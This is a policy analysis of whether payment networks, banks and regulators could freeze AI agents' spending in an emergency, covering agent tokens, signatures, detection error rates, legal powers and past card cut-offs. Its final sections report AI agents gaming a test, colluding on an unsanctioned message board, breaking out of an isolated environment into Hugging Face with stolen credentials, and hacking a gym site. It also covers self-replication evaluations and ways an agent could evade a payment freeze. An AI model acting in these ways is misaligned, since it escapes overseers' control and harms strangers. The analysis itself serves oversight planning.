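In the sample requests, the signature covers the website and the page but not the price or the goods. The shop can therefore use it to identify who is visiting, but has to find out in some other way what the customer allowed.

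If a company's agents malfunctioned, Visa could remove the company's key from the directory, but this would be a weak way to stop them. A shop or delivery company with a stored copy of the key would go on accepting signatures until it checked the directory again. More seriously, an agent without a valid signature is only unrecognised. Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for shops, lets each shop decide whether to block unsigned requests, challenge them, or allow them and keep a record. At a shop that allows them, the agent could still reach the checkout after the key was removed. Suspending a token avoids this problem because the payment itself fails.

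Cloudflare may be in a better position to act. It planned a ready-made rule that would let a website admit every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard. In an emergency, it could presumably write a similar rule that blocks one company's signed agents at every shop that had agreed to use the rule. Shops that use other content delivery networks would need their own rule.

Mastercard's Acceptance Framework works in much the same way but has a single tag for browsing and paying. *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025) describes a simple version, in which the shop only checks signatures and takes tokens through its usual card form, and a fuller one for shops that connect to agents directly. The fuller version gives the shop data on the basket, the spending limits and how long they last, and shows whether the agent was helping a shopper or acting alone. A shop could use this to refuse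 unattended purchases while still accepting those that a shopper approves individually, as a credential provider could with AP2's open mandates.

Mastercard's guide contains mistakes that could lead shops to recognise less agent spending. It tells shops to reject any signature valid for more than eight minutes, but the signature in its own example is valid for an hour. Part of its sample code accepts Visa's two tags and rejects Mastercard's, so a shop that copied the code would fail to recognise Mastercard's agents. These mistakes are easy to correct, but they are a good reason to test the checks at real shops before relying on them in an emergency.

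### What reaches the customer's bank

A shop can detect an agent from the signature on its web requests, while the network relies on the agent token. If an agent signs its requests but the customer pays with a card number she has typed in, the shop knows that an agent is involved and the bank probably does not.

Mastercard's guide bars agents from using a card that the customer has already stored with a shop, even when the agent has logged in to the customer's account. According to the guide, the bank could not recognise such a purchase as an agent's, and the network could not apply the right controls. This strongly suggests that a bank can recognise a purchase made with an Agentic Token as an agent's.

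A trial in Australia supports this. In January, Mastercard (2026) reported that an agent had bought cinema tickets with a Commonwealth Bank debit card, and that the issuer, the acquirer and the merchant could all see that an agent had paid. This partly answers the question of what the bank learns, which was left open when Agent Pay launched. But the bank described its part as "early, controlled trials", and Mastercard did not say whether the bank could see which company's agent had made the purchase. The bank would need to know this to refuse only that company's agents.

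In June, Visa (2026) announced that its tokens would give banks more detail about the type of transaction, where the token is being used and who is making the payment. Banks will also get a signal of how far to trust a token, based on how it was set up and how its user has behaved. Visa did not list the new data fields, so "who" might mean a named agent, an agent provider or only that the payer is an agent.

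The bank that receives a label also has to be ready to act on it. In April, Visa (2026) began a programme in Asia Pacific for banks to test agent payments in a controlled setting. Mastercard claims that nearly all issuers in Latin America are enabled for its agent tokens, according to The Paypers. That probably means agents can use those banks' cards, but it does not show that the banks have a rule for declining agents' payments. Each bank would have to write and test that rule.

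| Indicator | What the shop sees | What the network sees | What the bank sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the web request | The registered agent, if someone checks the signature | Probably nothing from the shop's check | Probably nothing |
| Data on what the customer allowed | The basket and limits, if the shop connects directly to the agent | The purchase instruction, for Visa's scheme | Unclear for most payments |
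| Agent token | What looks like a card number | An agent token and the company that requested it | In Mastercard's trial, that an agent paid |

Visa may still miss some agent purchases made with cards saved at shops. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), an agent can send the shop a Payment Account Reference, which identifies a card account but can't be used to pay. The shop can match this to the customer's saved card. If the shop then charged that card, the bank might see an ordinary repeat customer. To prevent this, Visa could forbid such charges, as Mastercard does, or require the shop to pass on the agent's label.

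### Five ways for an agent to pay

The networks can label payments with agent tokens, but agents have several other ways to pay.

| Type of payment | Does a card network see it? | Can the network label it as an agent's? | Who else could recognise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent token | Yes | Yes | The agent's company, and sometimes the shop and the bank |
| Stored or typed card | Yes | Not reliably | The shop, if the agent signs its requests |
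| Company or virtual card | Yes | Only if the card is reserved for agents and the network knows this | The company, or the business that issued the virtual number |
| Bank transfer or invoice | Usually not | No | The payer's bank, if the software identifies itself |
| Machine-payment system | Only if the money moves by card | Sometimes | The wallet company, the seller or the payment processor |

#### Stored and typed cards

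Many agents are not registered with a network. Mastercard's guide gives the examples of OpenClaw, Agent Zero and Hermes Agent, open-source programs that people run for themselves. It describes their users as real customers and advises shops to apply the security checks they use for any online purchase, rather than block an agent merely because it is unregistered. This is sensible advice for ordinary trading, but it means a freeze on agent tokens would miss these agents.

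Some of them may soon carry labels. Crossmint has connected its payment service, lobster.cash, to Agent Pay and is offering it first to OpenClaw users. Crossmint claims that people have deployed more than a million OpenClaw agents, according to PYMNTS's *Lobster.cash Teams With Mastercard to Secure Agentic Card Transactions*. That figure doesn't measure how many of these agents have ever bought anything, and their owners can choose whether to use the service.

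#### Company cards and bank transfers

If an employee's agent renews a software subscription with the company's card, the network receives the card, the amount and the seller, just as it would if the employee had renewed it herself. A company can make its agents much easier to recognise by giving each one its own virtual card number. The issuer of those numbers could then block all the agents' spending without blocking employees' cards, if the company had told it what the numbers were for.

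When an agent pays a supplier's invoice by bank transfer, Visa and Mastercard are usually not involved. The company's accounting software sends the bank an instruction that may look the same whether a person or an agent approved it. Only the bank or the software company could freeze these payments.

Most agent spending could turn out to be by businesses. After Visa's October earnings call, Hobart-Williams (2026) reported in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* that payments between businesses looked more promising than agents' consumer purchases, which were still few. The schemes' best-documented protections, such as passkeys and purchase instructions, mostly concern consumers approving their own purchases. A planner who looked only at shopping agents could therefore miss the fastest-growing area.

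#### Payments between machines

Agents also buy data, computing power and other online services from software, often for very small sums. With x402, the seller's server responds to a request with a price, and the agent's software pays and sends the request again. If it pays in stablecoins from a digital wallet, neither Visa nor Mastercard can decline the payment.

Cost is the main reason such systems exist. *Mastercard Agent Pay*, a blog post by the vendor ATXP, estimates that a card payment costs at least 10 to 30 cents in fees, while an x402 payment can cost less than a cent. ATXP has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the basic point is hard to dispute, because a 10-cent fee is impractical for a $0.002 data purchase.

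Other machine payments do involve the card networks. Visa's Intelligent Commerce Connect lets merchants accept purchases that agents start through Stripe's Machine Payments Protocol. A network should see any of these purchases made by card, but it can recognise the agent only if the credential or the message has a label. Mastercard should be able to recognise payments made through its own system, Agent Pay for Machines, but a bank would need the same information before it could refuse them.

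Visa wants to bring more of this spending onto cards. In June it demonstrated an early version of a tool that lets agents pay for digital services from the command line, the text window in which programmers type instructions. The tool uses Visa's tokens, so Visa could refuse the payments. Visa could also refuse payments from a stablecoin balance if the owner spends it through a linked Visa card. Visa says more than 160 programmes for such cards are live or in development. In June it also put its stablecoin settlement at about $7 billion a year, but that figure covers money moving between Visa and its banks and does not measure how much agents spend.

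Small payments can make coverage look better or worse than it is. A million data requests at $0.002 each cost $2,000, the same as 25 pairs of $80 shoes. If agents made all these purchases and used agent tokens only for the shoes, freezing the tokens would cover half of the agents' spending but only 0.0025 per cent of their payments. Spending is the better measure of financial loss, but the number and type of purchases could matter more for an agent buying services that let it keep operating.

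### Shopping traffic and completed purchases

Companies publish many figures about AI and shopping, but few of these figures count purchases that agents complete. In a referral, an AI system suggests a product, such as a pair of shoes, and sends the shopper to the shop's website, where she pays as usual. A freeze should not block referrals, because a person makes the payment.

Mastercard's guide cites Adobe data showing that AI traffic to US retail sites was 4,700 per cent higher in July 2025 than a year earlier. That is 48 times as much traffic, but it could still be a small share of the total if it began near zero. The guide also cites Visa's finding that nearly 47 per cent of US shoppers use AI agents for at least one shopping activity, which would include comparing prices. Walmart's poor results with Instant Checkout suggest that many people who like AI's advice still prefer to buy on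 the shop's own website.

| Figure | What it measures | How much it reveals about agents' spending |
|---|---|---|
| AI traffic to US retail sites up 4,700% in July 2025 | Visits | Very little |
| Nearly 47% of US shoppers use AI agents for shopping | People who use AI for at least one activity | Very little |
| Nearly 50 AI partners in production with Visa in October 2026 | Companies | Shows live services, but not their size |
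| Millions of agent transactions by the 2026 holiday season | Visa's forecast of purchases | Useful only once Visa reports the result |
| 68% of merchants think agents could start at least 10% of their online sales within three years | Merchants' expectations | A guide to their plans |
| AI could influence 55% of Australian consumer transactions by 2030 | A forecast that includes advice | Very little |

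*Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives the count of Visa's partners and reports that Visa expects the number to double in the coming months. The merchant survey comes from *Visa establishes an early position in agentic commerce infrastructure* (McKee, 2026), an analyst's report that S&P Global licensed to Visa.

The strongest evidence on volume is Visa's statement in October that agent transactions were still few. Visa has an interest in presenting its programme as a success, so an admission of slow progress is more credible than a forecast of growth. Even the forecast volume is small compared with Visa's ordinary business. If "millions" meant 10 million purchases spread evenly over November and December, agents would make about 164,000 purchases a day, or roughly one in every 3,800 of Visa's 630 million daily transactions.

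These figures are not enough for even a rough estimate of the share of agent spending that the networks can recognise. That estimate would require the value of purchases made with agent tokens and the value of everything else agents buy, including on ordinary cards, by bank transfer and through machine-payment systems. The networks could supply the first number. The second would require a survey of agent companies and businesses, because payment records alone often don't show whether an agent or its owner made a purchase. In the meantime, planners should assume that a freeze on agent tokens would miss a large part of agents' spending.

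### Guessing from behaviour

A bank that receives no label could try to guess which payments come from agents. It might look for a card used at many shops within a few minutes, or at the same second every night. Shops can observe more, including how a visitor moves between pages. Mastercard's guide recommends such behavioural clues only as the last of three layers, after signatures and the known characteristics of particular agents.

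Guessing works badly when agents are rare. Suppose a network handles 1 million payments, of which agents make 1 per cent. A detector catches 95 per cent of the agents' payments and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else's. (These figures are invented, and such accuracy may be optimistic.)

- Agents make 10,000 payments. The detector blocks 9,500 and misses 500.
- People make 990,000 payments. The detector blocks 9,900 of them.

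More than half of the blocked payments therefore come from people, even though the detector is right about 99 per cent of the time. That share depends heavily on how common agents are.

| Agents' share of 1 million payments | Agent payments blocked | Human payments blocked | People's share of blocked payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 99% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 9% |

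Visa describes its agent transactions as thin, which suggests that the first row is closest to current conditions. If Visa applied the detector to all its payments, it would block more than 6 million purchases by people every day. If the false alarm rate fell from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the detector would block only 990 human payments in the middle row, about 9 per cent of the total blocked.

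Even the poorer detector would block far fewer human payments than stopping every card, which would block all 990,000. In a severe emergency, officials might accept the detector's mistakes for an hour or two. They would struggle to justify them for a week, especially if it kept blocking the same people because their habits resembled an agent's.

A bank could reduce the harm by asking the customer to prove her identity before it declines a suspicious payment. Many online shops use 3-D Secure, a system that lets the bank do this during a purchase. According to Mastercard's guide, an agent typically can't complete the standard identity challenge for the cardholder. In the example, most of the 9,900 people could pass the challenge and finish their purchases, while most of the 9,500 agent payments would remain unauthenticated.

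This would require a change from normal practice, because Mastercard advises shops to skip the challenge for agents, or to let the payment continue if the challenge fails. During a freeze, shops would have to send suspicious payments through the challenge, and banks would have to decline those that failed. Newer versions of 3-D Secure let customers approve payments in their bank's app, so an owner could also approve a purchase that her agent had started. Triggering a challenge is probably the best use of behavioural guesses, because a wrong guess would delay most people by a few seconds instead of blocking their purchase.

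### Whether Intelligent Commerce Connect widens coverage

Intelligent Commerce Connect gives Visa a role in some purchases that use other companies' cards or protocols. According to PaymentsJournal, when an agent starts a purchase, the service picks a suitable card, replaces its number with a token and sends the transaction to the right network. Before giving the shop any payment details, it checks that the agent is within the limits its user set. Visa could use that check to refuse a company's agents.

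When Visa launched the service in April 2026, it listed four protocols that shops could use to receive agents' purchases: its own Trusted Agent Protocol, Stripe's Machine Payments Protocol, the OpenAI–Stripe protocol and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol. The service also works with token vaults run by other companies. Payments with other networks' cards are "subject to availability". The list does not include x402, although Visa had said in October 2025 that it was working with the cryptocurrency company Coinbase to make its own agent protocol compatible with x402.

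The service therefore widens coverage for agents and shops that choose to connect through it. It doesn't label an unregistered agent that types a card number into a shop's website, or cover bank transfers. Once the service has handed over a credential for a Mastercard payment, it would be up to Mastercard or the customer's bank to stop that payment.

Its small size is another limit. Mastercard's guide gave June 2026 as the target for general availability, but on 5 June McKee still described a pilot with eight partners. McKee expects some merchants to be wary of giving a card network more influence over their business. Acquirers may also object if large shops connect directly to Visa. But acquirers can offer the service under their own brands, which could bring in many smaller shops that would never connect to Visa themselves.

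A single connection also creates a single point of failure. If Visa blocked the wrong company, that company's agents might lose access to several networks at once. This risk is acceptable if Visa can lift the block quickly, and it is another reason to rehearse the procedure with a small test company.

### Whether shops will require labelled agents

Shops have good reasons to prefer labelled agents. A signature helps them admit a paying customer's agent and keep out bots that copy their pages or test stolen cards. It can also identify a returning customer, so the shop can fill in her details and credit her loyalty account. According to Visa's guide, proof of the agent's identity and purpose should also reduce fraud and disputed charges. Customers have a reason to use registered agents too, because American Express covers its cardholders for losses from an agent's error only when the agent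 is registered, according to Mastercard's guide.

The case for turning unlabelled agents away is weaker. A shop that refuses them loses sales to competitors that don't, and it may lose human customers whose browsers look automated. As long as agents' purchases are rare, most shops have little reason to spend money on a strict policy. They are more likely to make buying easier for labelled agents than to refuse the rest.

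Shops can also use labels to exclude agents. If many large shops followed United Airlines and Amazon in turning agents away, and used signatures mainly for that purpose, agent companies would have less reason to sign their requests, and a freeze would cover less agent spending. Networks could counter this by giving signed agents benefits such as higher approval rates or better protection in disputes.

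A shop that normally accepts unsigned agents can still prepare a stricter rule for emergencies. The rule would need to refuse the faulty company's signature and challenge unsigned automated visitors, since the same agents might otherwise return without a signature. A content delivery company such as Cloudflare could prepare the rule in advance and switch it on for every shop that had agreed.

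## Who could order a freeze, and past payment cut-offs

A block that takes effect within a minute is of little use if nobody will order it. A network that can refuse a company's agents may lack the legal authority to do so, or may have that authority but no duty to use it. Visa appears to have broad authority over agent companies, but its published terms don't require it to act.

### Authority without a duty to act

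| Who | Source of authority | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|
| Cardholder | Her right to withdraw her agent's permission | None to protect anyone else |
| Issuer | Its contract with her, and payment law | Some, which its regulator enforces |
| Payment network | Its rules for banks and its contracts with agent companies | Mostly what it has agreed to, unless a government orders more |
| Agent provider | Control of its own service | Depends on its contracts and consumer law |
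| Processor | Its contracts with agent companies and shops | Depends on those contracts |
| Government | Statute, without which it can only ask | More political than legal |

Banks have a fairly clear legal basis for freezing spending. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank's contract can let it block a card on reasonable grounds related to security or suspected fraud. The bank must tell the customer and lift the block once the reason no longer applies. An agent under a thief's control plainly meets that test. It is harder to justify a block when no theft is involved, such as when an agent keeps buying the wrong shoes within the limits its owner set.

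UK payment firms can also delay a payment for up to 72 hours, but only if they suspect fraud, according to A&O Shearman's *Modernising UK payments*. That might help with an agent's bank transfers. The same rule changes require 90 days' notice before a firm closes a customer's account. This shouldn't hinder a freeze, since suspending an agent's token leaves the account open.

Visa's contracts give it more freedom than the law gives a bank. In its 2025 terms for developers, Visa reserved the right to "suspend or terminate Your Developer Account at any time in its sole discretion". Under that wording, Visa could suspend an account without proving that an agent was faulty. But the suspension may not stop credentials that agents already hold, and large partners may have negotiated different terms.

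The terms for VisaNet Connect – Acceptance, a separate Visa product for submitting transactions, are more specific. Visa can end a company's access "at any time" on several grounds, including an instruction from the company's acquirer or Visa's belief that someone is misusing the service. Like the clause that lets Visa ask a company to delete its tokens, this one seems better suited to expelling a company than to pausing its access briefly.

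Visa's main rulebook governs the financial institutions in its system, so it applies to most agent companies only indirectly. The published version leaves out some details about network security, so banks may know of emergency procedures that outsiders cannot check. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa also released a framework for agentic payments on 18 April 2026. An agent company should find out whether that framework lets Visa suspend the company's agents, for how long, and whether the company could appeal.

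"Sole discretion" also leaves Visa free to wait. An official who asked for a freeze would depend on Visa's goodwill unless a law backed the request, and existing laws are poorly suited to this kind of emergency. In the UK, the Banking Act 2009 lets the Bank of England direct the operator of a recognised payment system, such as Visa Europe, to take specific actions. An operator that obeys is immune from claims for damages if the direction was meant to reduce a threat to the country's financial stability. A fault at one shopping company would hardly threaten financial stability, so Visa might have to obey without immunity.

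In the United States, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, but only after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. An attack by foreign hackers might qualify, but a faulty update at an American company would not.

### What British regulators have proposed

Denton (2025) makes the most direct proposal for a freezing power in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog. Denton works on payments at the Bank, but the blog does not set Bank policy. He argues that payments are a good place to control AI agents because a few large firms carry most payments. Those firms already monitor and block transactions under sanctions and money-laundering rules.

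Denton suggests registering the wallets that agents control, capping the value or number of their payments, and flagging unusual activity. He also suggests "pre-positioned denial of service powers against agents in high-risk situations", which would include a freeze. He leaves open who should hold these powers. The central bank could hold those related to financial stability, consumer regulators could run the register, or a new authority could do all of it.

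A central bank with the power to order a freeze would use it when agents threatened the financial system, but an intruder could take millions of dollars from one provider's customers without coming close to threatening the system. A consumer protection regulator would have reason to act much sooner.

The Bank's leadership has considered an emergency stop mainly for trading. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech in June, the deputy governor raised the possibility of "kill switches" that would halt trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a crash. On payments, she expected the biggest issues to be consent, disputes, liability and incompatible protocols, and did not mention a kill switch. The Bank's tests also focus on trading. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that its simulations will examine "herding",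 in which many trading agents react in the same way at once. These priorities make sense while agents buy so little, but they could leave payments without a plan when volumes grow.

The UK government has not proposed a freezing power either. The section on agentic payments in its *Modernising payment services regulation consultation* asks only whether the law on authentication, consent and liability needs updating for agents. This would be a convenient time to add a short rule that a serious malfunction is a valid reason to block an agent's payments, even when nobody suspects fraud.

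The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (July 2026) recommends common standards for liability, authentication and "Know Your Agent" identity checks. It also recommends that firms share reports of AI incidents and near misses, and that officials consider AI failures affecting several sectors at once in their emergency exercises. The plan does not recommend a freeze, but these exercises would be a good place to rehearse one.

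#### The FCA's expectations of banks

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, has come closest to creating a duty. In guidance published on 24 November 2026, it asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent at all, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Firms must also understand "the controls necessary to manage those risks in real time and in stress situations", according to the guidance quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. The FCA can fine firms that break existing rules and ban individuals from regulated work.

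A bank that could not pause its customers' agent tokens might struggle to meet this expectation. The guidance is less help with the companies that run the agents. Some will need FCA authorisation because their agents provide payment services, while others may fall outside the FCA's rules. The FCA can intervene if a company offers regulated services without authorisation, but a fully authorised company can still release a faulty update.

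Nikhil Rathi, who heads the FCA, told MPs in October that it was not asking for new powers over AI for now, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). But the FCA plans a framework covering agents' identity and delegated authority, and it will extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. Prompt reports would matter because nobody can order a freeze before learning of the fault.

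The UK government also plans to move the work of the Payment Systems Regulator into the FCA (*A Streamlined Approach to Payment Systems Regulation*, 2026). One regulator would then deal with both the banks and the networks, which should make it easier to decide whom to call.

Banks could rehearse sooner than that through Agentic Ready, Visa's programme for testing agents' payments with live cards at real merchants. Visa could add a drill in which it suspends a test company's agents without warning, records when the last payment is accepted, and checks that the bank's emergency contact answers the phone.

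### Three occasions when card payments stopped

| Event | Decision or start | Time to effect | What kept working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Russian business | Visa and Mastercard announced it on 5 March 2022 | About five days | Payments inside Russia with cards from Russian banks |
| Refusal of payments to WikiLeaks | Mastercard acted on 6 December 2010 and Visa on 7 December | Roughly a day | The same cards everywhere else, and donations by bank transfer |
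| Visa's European outage | A hardware fault on 1 June 2018 | Immediate, lasting about ten hours | About 90 per cent of attempted Visa payments, other cards and cash |

#### Russia, 2022

Visa and Mastercard had already blocked several Russian banks to comply with sanctions when they announced the wider suspension. Ukraine's government had asked for the wider suspension, but the companies made the decision themselves. The five days are a poor guide to how fast a network can act, because Visa said from the start that it would work with its clients to end transactions over the coming days.

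The suspension covered Russian banks' cards used abroad and foreign banks' cards used in Russia. It is the closest precedent for freezing a whole class of payments, and it worked because a card network can tell which bank issued a card and where the shop is. Among agents' payments, only those made with agent tokens can be identified as reliably.

Payments inside Russia continued because the country had moved them onto its own National Payment Card System in 2015. It built that system after Visa and Mastercard stopped serving several sanctioned Russian banks in 2014, so the first cut-off made the second much less effective. Agent companies could respond similarly to frequent freezes, and more cheaply, by moving their agents to stablecoins. This is a good reason to keep freezes rare and short.

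#### WikiLeaks, 2010

WikiLeaks began publishing secret US diplomatic cables in late November 2010, and Senator Joe Lieberman urged companies to stop serving it. PayPal cut WikiLeaks off a few days before the card networks did. It cited a State Department letter that called WikiLeaks' activities illegal, though no court had ruled on the matter.

The Associated Press reported in January 2011 that Teller, a company that investigated for Visa's European business, had found no breach of Icelandic law or Visa's rules. Visa kept the block in place. More than two years later, in April 2013, Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Valitor, the Icelandic company that had handled the card donations, to reopen the service.

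Stopping payments to WikiLeaks was technically simple because it received money through a few accounts. Agents spend money at thousands of shops, so a freeze has to work on the paying side. WikiLeaks donors had also chosen to give, so the networks could have waited for a judge, whereas waiting even a day to stop a runaway agent could be expensive. But the WikiLeaks case is strong evidence that private companies can impose a block under political pressure and leave it in place for years after an investigation has undermined the reason for it.

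#### Visa's outage, 2018

A switch in one of Visa's British data centres partly failed, and the backup did not take over. Charlotte Hogg, then Visa's chief executive in Europe, told MPs in a letter that 5.2 million of 51.2 million attempted payments had failed. At the worst moments, about 35 per cent were failing. Visa took about four and a half hours to shut down the faulty system completely.

Deliberately halting Visa payments in Europe over the same ten hours would have stopped all 51.2 million, nearly ten times as many. Freezing agents' payments would be far less disruptive. If Visa's forecast for the 2026 holiday season means 10 million agent purchases, a ten-hour freeze would stop about 68,000 of them worldwide.

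In a survey of 25 central banks, over 70 per cent called a 24-hour failure of key payment systems a "critical" or "significant" threat to financial stability. Only 8 per cent expected offline payments to be widely available during such a failure, according to a Reuters report reposted by the blog seemorerocks (2026).

The outage also gives reason to doubt that a network can safely apply a new rule within a minute. Visa took hours to isolate one fault, even though it knew its own equipment and had good reason to hurry.

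### The case for agreeing the power in advance

The best argument for settling beforehand who can order a freeze is that legal review can take much longer than applying the block. A network might need a minute to apply a block, and in that time the agents of the hypothetical provider from earlier sections would spend $48,000. If the network's lawyers first spend six hours deciding whether it may block the provider, the agents would spend another $17.3 million. Faster software could save at most the $48,000.

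It would also help if a contract named one party to act and set out what evidence that party needed. The provider, the processor, the network and the bank could each refuse the payments, so without such a contract each can reasonably hope that another will do it and take the blame for any mistake.

The most serious objection, illustrated by WikiLeaks, is that a government could call an agent company dangerous because it disliked the company's customers or politics. A freeze should therefore depend on what the agents are doing, such as making purchases their owners did not approve, and never on what their owners believe or support. It should also lapse, perhaps after 24 hours, unless a court or independent regulator renews it. Such a limit would have helped Valitor's customers, because the companies blocking them would have had to justify the block on the second day.

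Honest mistakes are more likely than political abuse. If the alarm about the provider were false, a six-hour freeze would hold up $17.3 million of purchases, the same sum that would be lost in a real attack if the freeze came six hours late. The false alarm would do less harm, because most of the delayed purchases can still go ahead later, while money that an intruder has spent may be gone. Where the evidence is weak, Denton's value caps would be a milder option. A temporary limit of $20 per purchase would stop the provider's $80 orders but still let its agents buy milk.

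Someone will still lose sales in a false alarm and may sue. Visa's "sole discretion" clause should help protect it from claims by the agent company, but shops and customers never signed that contract. The immunity in the Banking Act is a useful model, although a version for agents would need a lower threshold than a threat to financial stability. The agent version should cover only those who followed the agreed procedure, so that a careless network would still have to pay damages.

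Failing to freeze an agent's spending may also become expensive for payment firms. Freshfields (2026) describes a rule under which the sending and receiving firms share liability equally, up to £85,000, and warns that firms' total exposure could be large if the UK took a similar approach to agents. Banks that bore such losses would want a freeze quickly, perhaps too quickly. Freshfields suggests that banks share the risk with agent developers by contract. The same contracts could settle who compensates customers and shops after a mistaken freeze.

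#### The networks' interest in volume

Visa and Mastercard earn money when agents pay, and they are working hard to increase those payments. Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines in June with the support of more than 30 companies, and expects agents to trade with one another continuously at machine speed. A network that has spent years persuading shops to trust agents may hesitate to announce that a million agents have gone wrong.

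The Russian cut-off shows that the networks will give up revenue under enough pressure, since each earned roughly 4 per cent of its revenue from business connected with the country. But that pressure came from a war and from public opinion across much of the world, and a fault at an important customer would create much less. Agents still make few purchases, so agreeing to a freezing power would cost the networks little today. Regulators have good reason to ask for that power now, because it will be harder to obtain once the networks depend on the income from agents.

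A narrow power to freeze agent spending, agreed in advance, seems clearly better than improvising. Payment networks could write it into their contracts with agent companies without waiting for a new law. Regulators should also be able to trigger it, because a network may be slow to act against a valuable customer.

### Why one network or country is not enough

A customer can enrol cards from more than one network, and an agent whose Visa payment fails may try the customer's Mastercard. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 per cent of spending by a provider's agents goes through Visa and the rest through Mastercard, and that customers who account for half of the Visa spending have also enrolled a Mastercard. If only Visa imposes a freeze and the agents switch cards, the freeze stops 30 per cent of the spending instead of 60. To prevent this switching, Mastercard and American Express would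 have to take part in the freeze too.

Payments between bank accounts need their own arrangement. Visa has a separate rulebook for these payments in the UK (Visa, 2026), which lets it impose conditions on participation, so it might be able to keep a company's agents out of that service. For agents that use stablecoins, Denton points to the companies that issue the coins and the exchanges where people convert them into ordinary money.

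Competition law is one obstacle, because an agreement between rival networks to cut off the same company can look like an illegal boycott, especially if the company competes with their own services. Acting together would be much safer under an order from a public authority. Without one, each network would be wise to decide for itself based on shared evidence.

National borders also make a freeze harder to order. An American company's agent might use a British woman's card at a German shop. British regulators could press her bank to refuse the payment, but this would protect only customers of UK banks. American authorities have more influence over Visa and Mastercard, which are based in the United States, and could in principle obtain a worldwide block. Other governments might then object that the United States had cut off services their citizens and companies relied on, a worry similar to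 the one that led Russia to build its own payment system.

Breeden urges central banks and regulators to build cooperation before a crisis. She notes that in June 2026 G7 leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the financial risks of AI, and encouraged their cyber experts to share more information. For a freeze, cooperation could begin with modest steps, such as a list of emergency contacts who answer at any hour and a standard form for the order.

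The form would have to identify the agent company in a way every network could use. Visa and Mastercard each assign their own Token Requestor IDs, so an order that gave only a brand name could miss some of the company's agents or stop the wrong ones. The "Know Your Agent" standards that the UK plan recommends could supply a common identifier. The form should also state when the freeze ends. Otherwise one network might restore service while another kept blocking the same company for days.

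## What a spending freeze would stop in an emergency

Even if a freeze order reached every network in the right form, it would stop only payments. How much harm it prevented would depend on whether the agents had to buy anything. In the best-documented attacks of 2026, agents got nearly everything they needed without paying, though agents have also bought things their owners didn't want.

### When a harmful agent needs money

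An agent that escaped from its developer would need to rent computers to run on. A large fraud needs phone numbers, web addresses and perhaps advertising, and an agent would have to hire people for any physical task. If all of these require payments, a freeze could hold back an agent even if nobody can find it or understands its plans, which is a large part of the freeze's appeal.

An agent can often get the same things for free, which weakens this argument. It may already have access to its owner's accounts or its developer's machines, and many online services cost nothing. An agent that is good at hacking can also use other people's computers.

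It is easy to miss that a spending freeze wouldn't stop an agent from using accounts that bill in arrears. Cloud companies often charge for computing after the customer has used it, so an agent with the login could start a hundred servers, and the bank would receive no authorisation request until the bill fell due. An agent could also keep using prepaid credit. At a hypothetical price of $2 an hour, $1,000 of credit would keep a server running for 500 hours, or nearly three weeks into a freeze.

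Some harm involves no purchase. According to OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an agent exploited a flaw in a gym's website and cancelled a stranger's booking to move its owner up the waiting list. The accountancy body ICAEW describes reports that Google's Antigravity, a programming tool, deleted everything on a user's hard drive, and that another agent disrupted an Amazon cloud service for 13 hours. Amazon blames the disruption on a misconfigured role, not the AI.

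### What the self-replication tests measured

The best measurements of whether AI models can obtain money and computers come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, includes results from RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet.

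In one RepliBench task, the model has to pass the know-your-customer checks that financial services use to confirm a new customer's identity. In another, it has to buy computing power from a cloud company. Other tasks cover obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), copying them onto new computers, and keeping access to those computers. AISI normally gives each model ten attempts at a task.

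AISI tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. These rates combine all 11 evaluations, so they don't show how often a model passed an identity check. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to copy themselves onto the computers and stay there.

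A freeze would therefore have the advantage of making things harder for models at the stage where they otherwise do best. But an agent that can pass an identity check can open its own account, and a freeze on agent tokens would not affect that account because it would carry no agent label. The networks would have to find it by other means, probably the fraud checks they use for people.

The evaluations are also simpler than real conditions. UK AISI cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try to. But the results are now a year old, and newer models probably score higher.

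### Whether payment played a part in the 2026 attacks

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in an environment that it meant to isolate from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a several-day hack that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board to help one another cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack.

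OpenAI published a detailed chronology of the attack, and it records no purchase. The agents found substitutes for everything they might have bought:

| What the agents needed | Where they got it |
|---|---|
| Computing power | OpenAI's test machines, then Hugging Face's systems and a customer's container at the cloud company Modal |
| Internet access | Unknown flaws in a software store inside OpenAI |
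| User accounts | Passwords and access keys that people had left exposed online, including 14 in one public dataset |
| Storage and communication | Public Hugging Face datasets, a stranger's storage account, and public websites for sharing text and taking screenshots |

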